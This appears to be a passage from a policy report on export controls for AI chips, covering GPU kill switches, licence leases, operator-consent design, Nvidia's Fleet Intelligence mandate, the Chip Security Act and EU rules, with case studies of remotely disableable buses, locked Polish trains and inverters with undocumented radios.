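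Schneider and Zhang, in *Mourning for GPT-4o Boyfriends + Beijing Hates the H20?*, give several reasons why parts of the Chinese government might have wanted to criticise the H20. Its security agencies distrust foreign technology, its industrial ministries want companies to buy Huawei's chips, and its diplomats would prefer not to treat the return of the H20 as an American concession. Yuyuan Tantian's article also called the chip outdated and inefficient, which fits a wider campaign against buying it. These motives don't make the backdoor claim false, but they are a reason to ask for technical evidence.

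Schneider and Zhang also cite a Reuters report, published three days after the article, that American officials had secretly used tracking devices to follow some shipments of high-end chips. The report makes covert American tracking more believable, but it adds little to the case for a shutdown function, because following a shipment requires no change to the GPU's firmware.

### How close are chips that need permission to run?

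Ansari rated the readiness of 20 ways to govern AI hardware, on a scale with four levels: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. "Near-term" means that engineers could build it without fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. These are the ratings for the methods that could disable a chip:

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
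| Off-switches built into the hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote disabling or slowing | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Licences to use large amounts of computing power | Currently deployable as a reporting rule, requires R&D if the chip has to enforce it |
| Attestation combined with a cryptographic licence | Near-term if it builds on existing security features, requires R&D if it has to resist a government |

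Petrie was more optimistic about firmware. He estimated that a company could produce a proof of concept in about three months and a sturdier version in six, and deploy the system within a year. The system needs firmware checks, protection against downgrades and permanent memory that an owner can't easily alter. Nvidia's public description of the H100 suggests that the chip has all three.

Memory might be the tightest constraint. A chip could stop its owner from reusing a licence by burning a fuse for each licence used, but Petrie guesses that it might have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. Monthly licences for five years would use 60 fuses, while daily licences would use more than 1,800. If the chip had too few fuses, it could instead send the regulator a new random number each time it started and accept only a reply containing that number.

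Petrie concedes that someone with the right equipment could defeat the firmware version by tampering with the chip. Petrie's later hardware design is meant to fix this by spreading up to 10,000 small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a simple but essential function, such as addition or routing data. Each block generates a random number, waits for a signed licence that matches that number, and stops working when its allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable thousands of blocks without breaking the circuits beside them.

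A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 too low, because each block would also need protection against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage to make it skip a check. Even if the real figure were several times higher, the blocks would take up only a few percent of the chip. Designing the new chips and waiting for them to replace the old ones would cause the longer delay.

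These ratings are less reassuring for a suspicious customer than they may appear. Ansari and Petrie mostly ask whether an off-switch would keep working when the chip's owner knows about it and is trying to break it. A secret kill switch only has to work once, against an owner who doesn't know it is there, so it could largely do without the tamper resistance that most of the missing research concerns.

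### Who else could use an off-switch?

In its August 2025 post, NVIDIA called kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It pointed out that its GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, where a shutdown could kill people. This is a strong argument against an off-switch in every GPU, but a weaker one against the actual proposals, because CNAS wanted operating licences mainly for the specialised AI chips in data centres.

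The risk also depends on the type of switch. An intruder who steals the key for a direct shutdown command can turn off other people's GPUs. A stolen licensing key instead lets the thief issue unlimited licences, which would keep running the GPUs that the regulator wanted to stop. To shut GPUs down under a lease, an attacker has to prevent the regulator from issuing licences or stop them from arriving.

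If someone destroyed every copy of the licensing key, all the chips that depended on it would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which makes the key harder to destroy but gives thieves more copies to steal. A network failure could also stop chips without any attacker, so he suggests licences that last for days, along with emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage devices.

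A longer lease gives more protection against accidents, but it also lets a smuggler use a stolen chip for longer. With a 30-day lease, operators could keep running through almost any network failure, but a thief could also use the chip for up to a month.

Both sides cite the Clipper chip, the encryption chip that Reber used as his precedent. The US government pressed AT&T to put it in a phone encryption device that the company had launched in 1992. A system called key escrow would give the government access to the encryption keys. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the project ended in less than three years.

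NVIDIA takes the Clipper chip as proof that built-in access weakens security for everyone. Yuyuan Tantian says the US government learned from Clipper to add its backdoors quietly. Clipper is poor evidence for this claim, because the government announced it and the public argued about it from the start.

The Clipper chip supports NVIDIA's argument only in part. Its best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The equivalent for a GPU would be a smuggler evading the lease rather than a hacker shutting down a hospital. NVIDIA's mining limiter failed similarly, because miners found ways around it.

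Some proposals would require several governments to sign each licence, which Ansari suggests could reduce any one party's control over the off-switch. For a lease, whether it does depends on how many signatures are required. If *n* governments hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, then any *n* − *k* + 1 governments can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If six of nine governments must sign, any four can stop the chips. If all nine must sign, any one of them can use the lease as a kill switch.

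## What should user authorisation look like, and does it survive a mandate?

A lease that needs several governments' signatures protects those governments from one another but gives no say to the operator, whose GPUs stop if too many governments refuse to sign. Nvidia's diagnostic tools are supposed to be different because, as Reber argued, they run with the user's consent. But software that an operator agrees to once, at installation, may run for years, in new versions and for new purposes. Real authorisation has to be limited to particular actions and a set period, and the operator must be able to withdraw it.

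### A design that an operator could enforce

Seven elements would block the most likely abuses:

| Element | In practice | Abuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Off by default | A new server sends the maker nothing until somebody turns a function on | The maker collects data from customers who never noticed the setting |
| Separate permissions | Reading health data, verifying location, changing settings and installing firmware each need their own approval | A customer who wanted fault warnings has also accepted location checks |
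| Named approver | An identifiable person with the authority to decide signs each permission | A junior technician, or an intruder with a stolen password, enrols a whole data centre |
| Expiry date | A permission lapses unless the approver renews it | Access that staff granted for one repair stays open for years |
| Local switch | The operator can end the access on site, without the maker's help | The maker delays or ignores a request to leave |
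| Operator's log | A machine that the maker cannot reach records everything sent and every command received | Somebody misuses the access and then erases the traces |
| No loss of ordinary function | After a refusal, the GPU computes at full speed and keeps its warranty, drivers and security fixes | The maker obtains consent by threatening to make the GPU worse |

For example, a company with forty servers might issue these permissions:

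| Permission | Decision | Limits | Approver | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health data | Yes | Rounded temperatures, error counts and fault codes, every five minutes | Head of operations | 12 months |
| Location | Yes | Country only, once a month | Legal director | 12 months |
| Settings | No | | | |
| Firmware | One release | A single file, identified by its hash | Head of security | 48 hours |

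Permission to update firmware expires soonest because new firmware could bypass all the other limits. Location permission is the hardest to keep separate because every health message arrives with a network address, which can reveal where the GPU is. A company that allowed health data but refused location checks would have to send its messages through a relay or trust the manufacturer to discard the address.

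A written policy does not restrain a program that has administrator rights. The operator therefore needs a gate, meaning a small program on a separate machine through which all traffic to and from the maker has to pass. The approver signs each permission with a private key, and the gate lets a request through only if all four of these conditions hold:

valid signature AND permitted action AND time before expiry AND local switch on

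The gate must check expiry dates against the operator's own clock, because a maker that could set the clock back could make a permission last forever. When a permission expires, the maker loses its access and the GPU keeps running, whereas a GPU that runs on a lease stops when the lease lapses.

The gate can't fully control firmware, because the security processor on a Hopper or Blackwell chip checks only for Nvidia's signature. A better chip would require both the maker's signature, to show that the file is genuine, and the owner's, to show that the owner approved it. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that Nvidia founded with AMD, Google and Microsoft, already supports both. On a chip without this feature, an operator can check for approval before installation, by accepting only driver packages and firmware files whose hashes the approver has signed. This keeps unapproved firmware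 out of routine upgrades, but it would not stop an intruder who had taken over the server's management controller.

The log should make later editing obvious. A simple way is to store a hash with each entry, calculated from the entry and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = Hash(*h*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry and the plus sign means "followed by". Changing an entry from March would change every hash since March. If the operator copies the latest hash to another building each evening, nobody can change an earlier day's entries unnoticed.

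"Ordinary function" also needs to be defined. A customer who withholds health data cannot expect failure predictions based on it. Makers might also reasonably object that they need temperature records before replacing a burnt-out GPU under warranty. The operator could address this by including the relevant part of its own log with its claim.

### Who may consent?

Suppose a leasing company in Ireland owns a server, a cloud company in Malaysia operates it, and a start-up in Indonesia rents it to train a model. Any of the three might have the token and administrator rights needed to enrol the server in Fleet Intelligence.

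It would be fairer for each party to decide about the risks it bears. The operator could approve temperature readings on its own, since they mostly concern its cooling and repairs. Readings of how busy the arithmetic units are reveal something about the start-up's work, so the start-up should have to agree to them too. Location concerns the owner, who wants to know where its property is, and the operator, who may have promised an export agency not to move it. The start-up should know about location checks but not be able to veto them, because it may be the company the export agency is looking for.

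New firmware affects all three. If the start-up's systems release its model's decryption key only to GPUs running a particular firmware version, an update could lock the start-up out of its own model. The start-up needs notice before an update, and time to finish or move its work.

The drawback is delay, because attackers may have weeks to exploit a security flaw if three companies on different continents must all approve the fix. The contract can limit this delay, for instance by letting the operator install fixes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting within seven days unless another party gives a specific reason to wait.

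### How does Fleet Intelligence compare?

Nvidia's documented choices, before it made the service compulsory for anyone, match parts of this design:

| Element | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|
| Off by default | Yes until enrolment, after which nearly all monitoring is on |
| Separate permissions | Partly. Operators can turn off individual components, but one enrolment covers health data, inventory and attestation |
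| Named approver | No separate approval. Whoever has a token and administrator rights can enrol a server |
| Expiry date | On the enrolment token. Exports continue until somebody unenrols the server |
| Local switch | Yes, through the unenrol command or an outside firewall |
| Operator's log | Partly. The agent keeps its readings for 24 hours by default and can write samples to a file |
| No loss of ordinary function | Yes, as far as Nvidia's documentation shows |

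The local switch is the strongest part of user authorisation in Nvidia's agent, and the single enrolment is probably the weakest. A customer who enrols to get warnings about failing memory also sends serial numbers and a public internet address, unless an engineer finds the right settings. As Nvidia documents it, the agent does not involve the two most dangerous permissions, which are for changing settings and firmware.

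An operator could add most of what is missing without Nvidia's help. It could compile a version of the agent that sends fewer fields, require two people to approve an enrolment, and run a weekly script that unenrols any server whose approval has expired.

### What do European rules require?

The EU has two laws that cover some of the same ground, and both have awkward gaps where data-centre GPUs are concerned.

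The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of "connected products" rights over the data those products generate. A GPU server seems to qualify, since it collects data about its own use and can transmit it. But the definition excludes any product whose primary function is to store, process or transmit data for somebody other than the user. A server on which a carmaker trains its own models is therefore probably covered. A cloud company's server is probably not covered if the company is the user, because the server processes data for tenants. However, the law also counts someone with a temporary contractual right to a product as a user, so a tenant who rents a whole server can argue that it is covered.

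Where the Data Act does apply, the maker may use non-personal data from the product only under a contract with the user. It may not use the data to work out the user's business situation or production methods in ways that could harm the user commercially. It may pass the data to third parties only to fulfil that contract. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also, where feasible, give users direct access to the data by default. Fleet Intelligence's agent can already do something like this by writing its readings to a local file.

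These rules might not keep location data from an American auditor. Nvidia could write the audit into its contract, and supplying the data would then be part of fulfilling that contract. The customer might have a better defence in another part of the Data Act, which says that an unfair term about data is not binding if one company imposed it on another. A court would have to decide whether an export-control condition is unfair.

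The Cyber Resilience Act covers GPUs more clearly. It applies to hardware and software sold in the EU that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network, including components sold separately. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The main requirements start on 11 December 2027. They will not apply to a GPU that reaches the EU market before then, unless somebody substantially modifies it later.

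Several of the main requirements resemble the design above. Products must have a "secure by default" configuration, protect their programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised, and record access to data and functions. They must also process only the data needed for their intended purpose, but this rule is weakened because the maker defines that purpose. Nvidia would find it hard to justify collecting the public internet address if it sold Fleet Intelligence only as a way to predict faults, but easy if the service were also meant to catch smugglers.

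For security updates, however, the law favours automatic installation by default, with an easy way to opt out. This suits a home router whose owner will never think about firmware. According to the law's preamble, it may not suit equipment in professional networks, where an unexpected update can interrupt operations, so a data centre should be able to require separate approval for firmware updates.

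Neither law requires a named approver or an expiry date. The Cyber Resilience Act also does not stop a maker from supplying chips only to customers who agree to send it data.

### Nvidia turns a choice into a condition

Nvidia imposed such a condition on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first appearance in a week of congressional hearings. The company said the condition was meant to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" and that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes the wider programme as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

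The coverage figure is small compared with the estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. It also mostly counts GPUs whose operators chose to enrol, which a smuggler would not have done. If enrolment were required, a GPU's absence would be suspicious. For example, if Nvidia's sales records show that a company bought 5,000 GPUs and only 4,200 report in, an auditor would know to ask about the other 800.

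NVIDIA's announcement covers the requirement and its scope in two sentences. They don't give a start date or a penalty for refusing, define a neocloud, mention GPUs that customers have already bought, or explain whether a customer may turn off readings unrelated to identity or location. Of these omissions, the penalty matters most to an operator. If NVIDIA only stopped selling the operator new chips, the installed GPUs would be unaffected. Withholding drivers and security fixes would be harsher, because it would slowly damage machines the operator has already paid for.

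The service also cannot do everything described in the announcement. Its attestation check covers only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, so an older H100 is identified only by a serial number that software on the customer's own server reports.

Some customers will accept the condition gladly. In November, the US Commerce Department began requiring export licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion more likely. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server company International Computer Concepts, which has a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers win approval. He also said the new rules risked "vilifying an entire region", because honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced more paperwork.

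His answer shows how commercial pressure can produce consent. Nobody forces his customers to enrol, but few will refuse if that means waiting longer for GPUs or getting none.

### What does the Chip Security Act contain?

Congress may soon make Nvidia's policy a legal duty for the whole industry. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The Act's sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, then proposed adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips exported to, or moved within, any foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip.

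The options include:

- regular inspections or stock counts at the approved site
- regular declarations that every chip is accounted for, from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that the Commerce Department considers reliable
- "ping-based" location verification, which is the delay check with landmark servers

The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 draft, had a fourth option for any other method that could establish a chip's location "with significant confidence". The bill calls the declarations "attestations", although the chip does not sign them.

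The declarations are the easiest option for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. A foreign neocloud could use them only if the Commerce Department judged it reliable, so it would more often have to accept inspections or software instead. This may partly explain why Nvidia aimed its own requirement at neoclouds outside the United States, though the company has not given that reason.

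Supporters have said that the industry would choose the mechanism. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes chipmakers as free to adopt any feasible method, possibly including inspections. But under Huizenga's later text, the Commerce Department may require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so a company in Malaysia could have only one option.

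The department would have 210 days to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. If the president signed the law on 31 December 2026, those deadlines would fall on 29 July, 27 September and 31 December 2027. European buyers would get both the Cyber Resilience Act's protections and the American location requirement in December 2027. Huizenga's text allows for some conflict by requiring the department to clarify how the rules would work in countries with data privacy or data localisation laws, and to be flexible where necessary.

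Rehman (2026), a blogger who supports chip tracking, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the May 2025 bill had allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. Stronger mechanisms might now take about four years. Rehman also argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice rather than "periodic", because a company that knows the date can move incriminating items off the site before the auditors arrive. This criticism is sound, although the Commerce Department could require surprise visits in its rules.

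The department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would add work for only ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. That is too few people to inspect data centres around the world, so the system would depend mostly on what companies and their software reported.

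The bill is close to passing. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within the week. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news summary, says the negotiated text includes the Chip Security Act. The Act was not yet law on 9 December, and its details may differ from Huizenga's June version.

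### Would the Act require or forbid a kill switch?

Under Huizenga's text, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that hinder what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only inside a permitted area.) The same clause applies to mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and a similar clause applies to location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

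CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of the bill's critics, goes further and states that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes does not support this. A law that does not direct an official to do something may still allow it, and the clause does not limit what a chipmaker builds voluntarily. A court would probably treat the wording as a sign that Congress did not want the department to demand kill switches. That gives a customer in another country some reassurance about the US government's intentions, but it does not guarantee that the chip has no kill switch.

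The bill has moved away from disabling chips. The marked-up draft of July 2025 still shows a passage directing the department to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include slowing them or shutting them down. Huizenga's version has no such passage, but it keeps a general instruction to study any other suitable method of preventing unauthorised use, so a future Commerce Secretary could still study such changes.

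### Is the smuggling serious enough?

The argument for a mandate starts with the export agency losing track of chips once they leave the country. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that the agency has "no reliable way" to know where they end up. Smugglers often buy through shell companies in countries without restrictions. The AI Frontiers article also cites a New York Times report of a market vendor arranging a shipment to Shenzhen worth over $100 million, and a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

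Nvidia used to play down chip diversion. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion", which it called "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Even if that comparison were right, small-scale diversion could still matter, because a few thousand of the best chips could be enough for a weapons laboratory or one competitive AI model.

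The company's position had weakened by early December. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reported that Huang admitted to Congress, after 11 hours of questioning, that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said the company had not known. That defence is an argument for better tracking, since a maker that does not know where its chips are cannot keep them out of China.

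Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records senators asking about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of Megaspeed's former executives. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over smuggled GPUs, and the company says that verifiable evidence does not support the reports about it. In his written statement, Huang offered Fleet Intelligence as part of the answer. When he opened the hearing, Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight".

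A good objection to Nvidia's requirement is that it burdens the wrong people. The Indian pharmaceutical company was not a neocloud, so the November policy would not have covered it. The Chip Security Act would do better because it applies to the exported chips, whoever buys them. But neither would catch a Chinese company that rents GPUs legally installed in Malaysia, which was another of Scott's complaints. The Commerce Department's new rules on remote access would have to cover such rentals.

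### Is a mandate feasible, and what would it cost in trust?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Foster's unconfirmed account that Nvidia privately told him it could meet the requirements. Nvidia has since required its own customers to use a location tool, so it can't easily argue that every kind of location reporting is infeasible.

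The association may have a better case for the word "untested". Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can gather reports from cooperative customers on a large scale, but nobody has shown that a system covering every exported AI chip would withstand smugglers trying to fool it. Nvidia's capabilities are also a poor guide to what smaller chipmakers can do within a year.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues against the bill on security grounds. It warns that the mechanisms could give attackers new ways in, and that smugglers could easily fake a location that the device reports or that a checker infers from nearby networks. It also cites the Clipper chip, which only one commercial phone included. The warning about faked locations applies directly to the compute zones and network addresses in Fleet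 Intelligence. The risk of new ways in depends on the mechanism, since new firmware that answers pings might add a vulnerability to a GPU but an in-person inspection would not.

Foreign bans are the largest commercial risk. The Chinese regulator was already citing American calls for tracking in 2025, when the Chip Security Act was only a bill. An enacted law would give any government that distrusts Washington a much better reason to avoid American chips, and would give customers reason to expect the next law to go further.

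Supporters can answer that China would have promoted Huawei's chips anyway, and that a Chinese ban matters little if Congress blocks the best chips from going there. That answer doesn't cover countries such as Brazil and Malaysia, where customers can still buy American chips but might come to prefer ones that don't report to anyone. The July 2025 draft offers these customers an incentive by suggesting that verified chips could qualify for larger and faster shipments. Under Huizenga's text, the department would compare American chips with foreign competitors every year, and could waive the requirements if they became an undue burden on American competitiveness.

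### What can a mandate leave to the operator?

Under a mandate, the operator can no longer refuse authorisation without consequences, but a law or contract could still preserve most of the design's other protections.

An audit of identity and location needs very little data, and could consist of 12 monthly reports a year giving a GPU's signed identity and country. At its default settings, Fleet Intelligence sends 525,600 health messages a year from each server, along with disk serial numbers and a record of how busy each type of arithmetic unit has been. A mandate that respected separate permissions would require only the 12 reports and let the customer decide whether to send the rest. The operator could still name an approver and keep its own log, and the duty to report could end when the operator sells or scraps the GPU.

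The local switch would still work, but using it would attract attention. Under Huizenga's text, the final rules may require a report to the export agency whenever a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. At first, the agency would find it hard to tell an operator that cut the connection for privacy from someone who had stolen the chip.

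Neither Nvidia's announcement nor Huizenga's text provides for disabling a GPU that stops reporting. The operator might face an inspection, a fine or a refusal of future sales, but could keep using its GPUs in the meantime. According to Bot Mutiny, Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check that the licence is valid before the chip can connect. An operator that refused to report a GPU's location could then lose the use of it.

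## What have inspections of other connected machines found?

No outsider has publicly demonstrated a hidden tracker or licence check in an Nvidia GPU. Investigators have made more progress with other machines that makers could still access or disable after the sale. Their methods ranged from sending questionnaires to taking machines apart, and only some would work well on a GPU.

### A bus in a mine

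Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, has more than 100 electric buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. In 2025 it tested whether anyone could use such a bus for spying or stop it remotely. It took a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL into a mine at Sandvika, near Oslo, where the rock blocked outside signals. Bus-News' *Norway* reports that Tor Indstøy of the telecoms company Telenor and Arild Tjomsland of the University of South-Eastern Norway helped with the tests. MojaNorwegia's *China Could Shut Down Buses in Oslo. Test Reveals Major Security Risks* reports that the testers took the buses apart.

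Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how the Yutong bus uses a Romanian SIM card for a mobile connection that gives the manufacturer access for diagnostics and software updates. The connection reaches the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely, and the testers ruled out shutting it down remotely.

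In *Lion Cage*, a set of slides about the test, Indstøy and Tjomsland made the stronger claim that the Yutong bus's manufacturer could "remotely change, disable or destroy software". Doing so would require the ability to replace the software, not just read diagnostic data. GPUd, the monitoring program on which Nvidia built its agent, also combines diagnostics with software replacement when it updates itself automatically.

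Ruter also stated in its announcement that the buses' cameras were not connected to the internet. In their slides, Indstøy and Tjomsland reported that this was true of the exterior cameras, but described the interior camera system in both buses as online, with a connection to a partner company in Sweden.

Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible", Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports. It said the communications unit was not physically connected to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said remote updates needed the operator's explicit approval and affected only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

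This does not fully answer Ruter's concern about the battery and power supply. A bus without power stops, even if nobody can control its steering or brakes remotely. If Yutong counts the power supply as part of propulsion, the two accounts contradict each other. Neither Ruter's announcement nor the slides contain the firmware code or recorded commands that would settle the question.

The Danish transport company Movia drew a more reassuring conclusion from the same research, that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus (Fortune, *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback*, 2025). That fits Ruter's conclusion if "control" means driving the bus, since Ruter also said that nobody could operate it remotely.

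Ruter did not report that anyone had shut a bus down. A mine is a good place to trace a machine's connections without interference, but it also blocks any real command from the manufacturer. The test is therefore better evidence that a path into the bus exists than of what Yutong has sent along it.

#### Would removing the SIM card be enough?

Bus-News reported that Ruter could isolate a bus immediately by removing its SIM card. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) later disputed this in *ITS Norway mener*. They wrote that nobody had demonstrated removing the card during the test, and that the testers had only suggested that an operator might disconnect the whole communications module.

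They questioned the simpler fix because a manufacturer could hide an electronic SIM inside a microchip, and a modern vehicle may also receive signals through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite. They expected further tests in autumn 2026. In August, Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) wrote in *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026) that too little is known to judge whether technical changes to the buses are possible or sensible.

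The ministry also wrote that such weaknesses could affect every type of modern bus, wherever it was built. Ruter's choice of vehicles could suggest otherwise. In *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*, the German transport magazine Nahverkehrspraxis asks why the testers did not use a modern European bus with online functions for comparison. This is a fair criticism of any claim that Chinese buses are worse than European ones, but it does not weaken the finding about the Yutong bus.

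#### What paperwork can add

Other Yutong customers have looked mainly at documents and settings. In September 2026, Movia released a review by the accounting firm EY that found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. The review gave Yutong 100% for documented alignment on software updates. But EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*.

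How Yutong buses receive updates also differs between countries. The ACT Government's *Sovereign control of Yutong buses* (2025) states that Canberra's Yutong fleet has never had remote updates enabled and that local staff install new software. The British transport secretary similarly said that Yutong buses in the UK receive their updates in workshops, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026).

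If these accounts are accurate, a manufacturer can support a connected vehicle without changing its software from abroad. They also suggest that the Norwegian test results may not apply elsewhere, because a bus in Canberra may have different settings from one in Oslo. Findings about one GPU may not apply to another either, since an H20 in China could run different firmware or settings from an H100 in Germany.

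### Trains that stopped in a rival's workshop

The railway company Koleje Dolnośląskie, in south-western Poland, bought 11 Impuls trains from the Polish manufacturer Newag. Each needed a major service after a million kilometres (Titterington, 2024, *Hacking a train*). An independent workshop, SPS, got the work, but the trains would not run afterwards. At one point, six of the railway's longest trains were out of service, and it had to cut its timetable.

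Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains*, the 20,000 pages of instructions did not mention one. SPS's mechanics and electricians could not find the fault, and the company faced contractual penalties of more than $1,000 a day for a stationary train. Someone at SPS searched Google for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a group known for winning hacking competitions.

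The researchers extracted the software from the trains' control computers and compared locked trains with working ones. They found instructions that disabled a train under particular conditions and displayed false error codes. The conditions included reaching a certain date and going a long period without normal running.

Jakub Stępniewicz, one of the researchers, explained this "idle timer" at a hacker conference in December 2023. A train locked if it went more than 10 days without travelling at 60 km/h or faster for at least three minutes. This would lock a train in pieces in a workshop but not one in regular service. PC Gamer's *They're putting DRM in trains now* reports that some trains also locked while parked. The limit then rose to 21 days, and a new condition locked trains that stayed at the workshops of Newag's main competitors, including SPS.

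The locations are the strongest evidence of intent. Safety might justify stopping a train that had stood unused for weeks, but it doesn't obviously justify checking whether the train is in a competitor's workshop. The researchers also found a combination of key presses that unlocked a train, which suggests that somebody designed the lock and wanted a way to undo it.

Newag blamed poor work by the independent workshops. It threatened the researchers with legal action when the findings became public, according to Hackaday's *Polish Train Manufacturer Threatens Hackers Who Unbricked Their Trains* (2023). Its copyright lawsuit against SPS and the Dragon Sector researchers began on 28 August 2024 and sought almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million). Newag conceded that the researchers had not modified the trains' software, Woźniak reports in *Newag admits*.

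That concession helps the researchers because it rules out that they planted the locks themselves. It does not establish who wrote the code, who at Newag knew about it or why it was there. That would take internal documents or witnesses.

The locks meet this report's definition of a kill switch, even though nobody had to send the train a command. Someone other than the operator had chosen the conditions for locking, and the train checked them itself, so blocking its internet connection would not have affected the idle timer.

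### Radios that nobody has shown the public

Inverters convert the current from solar panels into a form the grid can use. Many have a connection for remote maintenance, and utility companies normally install firewalls to stop the inverters from communicating directly with China. A second, hidden connection could bypass those firewalls.

On 14 May 2025, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters while taking equipment apart to check its security. One source said that experts had also found undocumented devices in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. The full report, carried by TechCentral, mentions cellular radios in the batteries but does not say what kind of device was in the inverters.

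By one industry estimate, Chinese-made inverters connect more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity to the grid. Experts told Reuters that an attacker could cause widespread disruption by controlling 3 to 4 gigawatts, which is at most 2% of that capacity.

But the public evidence is thin. The sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not determine how many machines the experts had examined. Without a model number, no other laboratory could buy the same inverter and check the claim, and no manufacturer could respond to it. The US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington accused unnamed critics of "distorting and smearing" China's achievements in infrastructure.

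The US energy department was more cautious than the sources, who had warned that the grid could be physically destroyed. It said manufacturers often failed to document functions fully and that an undocumented function "may not have malicious intent". For example, a manufacturer might use the same circuit board in several products, though only some of them need its radio. Even so, a buyer who does not know about the radio cannot put a firewall in front of it.

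Schneier's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* called the Reuters report "a weird story". The report and China's accusation against Nvidia two months later are both weak because outsiders have to trust officials or their unnamed colleagues. But Reuters' sources described a physical discovery, while the Chinese regulator did not claim that anyone had opened an H20 and found something.

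### Attackers using the maintenance entrance

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can turn the machine off, so a flaw in the BMC's login can give a stranger a working kill switch even if the manufacturer was honest.

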